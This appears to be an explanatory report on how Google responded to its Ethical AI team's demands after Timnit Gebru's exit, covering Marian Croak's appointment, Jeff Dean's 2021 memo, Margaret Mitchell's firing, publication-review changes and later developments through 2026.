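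Google had been most willing to change procedures, and had given up little control over information or authority. That was a bad sign for the Ethical AI team, which wanted executives to explain a decision they had made in private and to give the team a say in who managed it. The team was also tiny compared with the walkout, though more than 2,600 colleagues had signed the petition supporting Gebru. The walkout demand most like the one about Kacholia was to change whom the chief diversity officer reported to, and Google had not made that change.

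## The review's outcome and how it compared with the demands

On 18 February 2021, two months after the letter, Google announced a change to the Ethical AI team's reporting chain. The next day it told staff that the review was over, and a few hours later it fired Margaret Mitchell.

### Croak's appointment

Google moved ten teams that worked on AI ethics, fairness and accessibility, including Ethical AI, into a new centre under Marian Croak, the vice president who had moderated the December meeting. A person familiar with the changes told Grant and Bass that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. Croak would report to Dean.

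This met the team's demand about Kacholia, but Bengio also lost his responsibility for the team, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). He was the team's ally, and the researchers had complained that Kacholia bypassed him. Dean ended up closer to the team, with only Croak between him and the researchers.

Croak had done pioneering work on carrying voice calls over the internet. At Google she had worked on projects such as public Wi-Fi for Indian railways, and most recently on keeping the company's services running. Axios pointed out that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. In a video announcing her new job, she said the field was full of conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way".

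Researchers do disagree about what fairness means, but the dispute at Google was about an order to retract a paper and the way Gebru lost her job. Gebru had objected to Pichai's phrase "de-escalation strategies" because it treated her tone as the problem, and Croak's appeal for diplomacy was open to the same objection. According to VentureBeat, neither the video nor the accompanying blog post mentioned Gebru, Mitchell or the team's request to rebuild trust. Croak named self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as possible areas of work but did not mention large language models.

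Several members of the team learned about their new boss from a Bloomberg story the night before the announcement. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* reported that Hanna called the news "a betrayal" and said Google had acted behind the team's back without addressing its demands. She was right that Google had not consulted the team, but removing Kacholia did address one demand. Gebru, who had admired Croak and confided in her, told VentureBeat it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimising what Dean and his subordinates had done.

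Croak did not answer these criticisms directly. At a staff meeting the next day, she warned that it would take time to address the ethics researchers' concerns and repair the harm to Google's reputation. She asked staff to hold her "fully responsible" for the effort, according to a recording that Reuters heard.

### Dean's February memo

On Friday 19 February, Dean told staff that the review had ended. Google declined to say what it had found. It announced four changes instead:

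- Google would judge vice presidents and more senior executives partly on diversity and inclusion goals.
- It would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees.
- Human resources staff would review "sensitive" employee exits.
- Google would clarify its process for approving research papers.

The reports differ on the first change. Axios wrote that Google would tie executives' pay to the goals. Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV, and CNN's, republished by Soga TV as *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, referred to performance evaluations instead. All three outlets had seen a copy of the message. A poor evaluation can reduce an executive's bonus, so Axios may have been describing the likely effect, but the link to pay is less certain than Axios's wording suggests. Bloomberg's source also said the changes came in an email from Pichai that included Dean's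 comments, whereas Axios and CNN described a memo from Dean.

Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and added, "And for that, I am sorry." He also regretted that Gebru's exit had led some employees to question their place at the company. His apology went further than Pichai's in December, which covered only the effect on staff, because Dean admitted a fault in how Google had behaved. But he addressed it to staff, not directly to Gebru. He apologized for insensitivity and did not say that Google had been wrong to order the retraction or to end her job.

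Gebru replied on Twitter that she was fired for asking for things, and that Google now said it should "probably do some of the things" she had asked for, without holding anyone accountable. She had a good case that the changes reflected her requests. In her email to the Brain Women and Allies list, she had complained that managers faced no consequences for missing diversity goals, and Google was now introducing a consequence. She had also asked for a more transparent publication process as a condition of taking her name off the paper, and Google was promising a clearer process.

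The human resources check seems designed to prevent another exit like Gebru's. Someone outside the dispute might have stopped Kacholia from ending Gebru's job by writing to her personal email while she was on holiday. But the check would not have given Gebru a way to contest the decision, since human resources also works for management.

An anonymous employee told CNN that Dean's message was "a non-apology" and "vague and hand-wavey". Hanna had tweeted the day before that there was "zero accountability for anything that's happened for the past three months". The memo gave her little reason to change her mind, because it did not name any executive who had made a mistake or announce any discipline.

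### Mitchell's firing

Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired" that afternoon. Google had locked her out of its systems five weeks earlier and begun investigating her. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including through the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission.

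People who knew about the case gave reporters a more sympathetic account. One told Axios that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Another told Bloomberg that Mitchell had sent emails she and Gebru had exchanged about discrimination to a personal Google Drive and other addresses. Mitchell tweeted that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

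These accounts can all be true. An email about discrimination may well contain private information about other employees, and moving it to a personal account can break a security policy whatever the motive. It is harder to tell whether Google would have fired a less critical employee for the same conduct. Shortly before the investigation, Mitchell had sent the company an email calling Gebru's firing "a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat. She had also mocked Pichai's meeting with leaders of historically Black colleges on Twitter, and she belonged to the newly formed Alphabet Workers Union. Google published no evidence that would let outsiders compare her case with others.

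Google removed the team's leader at a bad time. It had just promised to handle sensitive exits more carefully, and the new structure under Croak was meant to give the team a fresh start. The researchers got a new boss and lost their team leader within two days.

### Changes to publication review

Google Research executives spent part of that Friday's staff meeting discussing how the company approves papers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* carried the Reuters account of an hour-long recording of the meeting. Maggie Johnson, the unit's chief operating officer, said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through the reviews. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin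 Ghahramani, a senior research director who had joined in September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

Carlini's complaint about Google's lawyers shows why those rules mattered. In an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February, he wrote that the lawyers had made his team replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and delete their finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google told Reuters that it had no objection to the paper's topic and had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were inaccurate. That might justify removing a word like "breach", but it is less convincing for "concerns", which has no obvious legal meaning.

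The questionnaire would probably let researchers with ordinary papers know sooner that they were free to publish. It would help less with papers like Gebru's or Carlini's, which would still go to extra review. In another memo that February, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in advising research leaders on sensitive work, according to Bloomberg. Some researchers thought the lawyers were already too involved. The process could therefore be stricter as well as clearer, and Dean did not say whether the ethics researchers could criticise technology that Google was selling.

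Dean did explain his objection to Gebru's paper. He said he wanted research on topics like the environmental costs of technology, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. This is a more serious complaint than missing references. If the figure was that far off, a reviewer should have asked for a correction. Gebru defended the citation by saying that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same work, which makes it a reasonable source but does not show that the number was right.

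By then the paper was already online. A version posted in January carried no Google affiliation and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name had been removed because of a company order.

### The demands and the results

The table compares the eleven demands in the team's letter with what Google is known to have done by the spring of 2021.

| Demand | Result | What happened |
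| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove Kacholia from the reporting chain | Met in effect | Google moved the team under Croak |
| Offer Gebru her job back at a higher level | Refused in practice | Google did not bring her back |
| Have Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru | Partly met | Dean apologised to staff for the handling of her exit, but not directly to her; no reported apology from Kacholia |
| Hold the executives involved accountable | No evidence found | Google announced no discipline, and Dean kept his post |
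| Explain the dismissal | Refused | Google withheld the review's findings |
| Stop calling it a resignation | No evidence found | Dean wrote of Gebru's "exit", but Google did not withdraw its earlier claim |
| Be open about how Google reviews papers | Partly met | Google promised clearer steps and named people accountable for each, but did not say who had judged Gebru's paper |
| Commit publicly to research integrity | No evidence found | Executives praised self-critical research at a private staff meeting |
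| Investigate the handling of workplace complaints | No evidence found | Google planned a racial equity assessment, which may or may not have covered complaints |
| Train managers in racial literacy | No evidence found | Google announced other diversity measures |
| Do not punish Gebru's supporters | Disputed | Google fired Mitchell and cited security violations |

Google may have acted on a demand marked "No evidence found", for example by training managers without telling reporters. But VentureBeat asked a spokesperson on 19 February what the company had done to meet the team's demands, and received no details.

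The racial equity assessment was potentially the most useful of the extra measures. Johnson told the staff meeting that Google's AI organisation was hiring a consulting firm to carry it out, the department's first such audit, and that she expected recommendations "that are going to be pretty hard". The team's letter did not ask for this, as far as the published extracts show, but it fits the researchers' wish for something more concrete than promises.

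The demand about Kacholia was the only one Google clearly met, and the company did not say it was granting it. Google presented her removal as a side effect of putting scattered teams under one leader, which let it solve a practical problem without conceding that she had done anything wrong. The researchers no longer answered to someone they distrusted, but they had won no say in who managed them, and Google could rearrange the teams again at any time.

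### The team in the spring of 2021

Bengio resigned on 6 April, effective at the end of the month. In his farewell email he wrote that leaving his "wonderful team" was difficult, and he did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. Grant and colleagues reported that he was leaving to pursue other opportunities. Google had cut his role in February, but he did not give that as a reason for leaving.

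Bloomberg reported low morale among the remaining members of the Ethical AI team. Managers had said they would replace Gebru and Mitchell at some point, and other researchers said they were interviewing elsewhere. Hanna said it felt as though the team was "in a holding pattern". Dean had also told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he wanted them to discuss existing ways to reduce a harm and did not expect them to invent new ones. This request was close to his original criticism of the paper.

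The team's study of how well software detects pedestrians with different skin tones had resumed after Gebru's exit interrupted it, but Waymo would review the results before deciding whether the researchers could publish them. The new publication process had evidently not removed the kind of control the team had objected to in December.

Bloomberg spoke to other researchers at Google on the responsible use of AI who were "more sanguine about their prospects", although none would be quoted. A company spokesman pointed out that hundreds of people worked in the area and had produced more than 200 publications in a year. Ethical AI was therefore a small part of Google's work on the subject, but the number of papers is not good evidence of independence.

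Google employees rate their managers every year, and Dean's approval rating on diversity and inclusion had fallen by 27 percentage points to 62 percent, according to poll data that Bloomberg saw. The poll data doesn't establish the cause, but the dispute is the obvious explanation. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist who had known Dean for 30 years, called him "a good human being" and said he was distressed about what was happening to the group. People inside Google said that Dean had not responded to requests to discuss it one-on-one.

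### What happened to the commitments

In February 2025, Google dropped its goal of hiring more people from underrepresented groups. Fiona Cicconi, Alphabet's chief people officer, told staff that the company would "no longer have aspirational goals", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). Alphabet also cut a line about making diversity "part of everything we do" from its annual report, where it had appeared every year since 2021. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, called the decision "a real attack on gains that workers have made".

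Google cited court decisions and President Trump's executive orders. Liedtke (2025) explained in *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* that the company sells cloud services to the government, and that one order threatened contractors with financial penalties for diversity programmes the administration considered illegal. Gebru had worried in December 2020 that opponents would attack a policy linking executives' pay to diversity, and by 2025 they were attacking almost every kind of corporate diversity programme.

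It is unclear whether Google still evaluates executives on diversity. Cicconi's announcement was about hiring goals, and the company was still reviewing its other programmes. Google could keep the evaluation without a numerical target, but executives would find it easier to pass. Only this change of February 2021 gave senior managers a personal reason to act, so losing it would matter more than losing any of the others.

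Google's leadership became somewhat more diverse while the goals lasted. Black people held 2.6 percent of leadership posts in 2020 and 5.1 percent in 2024. The share for Hispanic people rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent, and for women from 26.7 to 32.8 percent. Pichai had set a leadership target months before Gebru's exit, so the evaluations can account for only part of these increases, and perhaps none.

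Dean stayed at Google for another five and a half years and became its chief scientist. In August 2026 he announced that he was leaving to start a company with several colleagues, with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai said that Dean was leaving on good terms after 27 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Neither report connects his departure with the events of 2020, and Google's investment in his new company indicates that it was not disciplinary.

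Gebru still writes in her social media profile that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and raising awareness of discrimination at work. Her book *Deep Unlearning*, which Simon & Schuster describes as part memoir and part manifesto, will come out in the United States in February 2027.

Gebru has also gone further than her team's letter, which asked Google to protect research that might hurt its revenue. Asked in June what American science needed, she told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that its incentives had to be separated from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". In October 2026, according to Democracy Now!, she accused the heads of AI companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.
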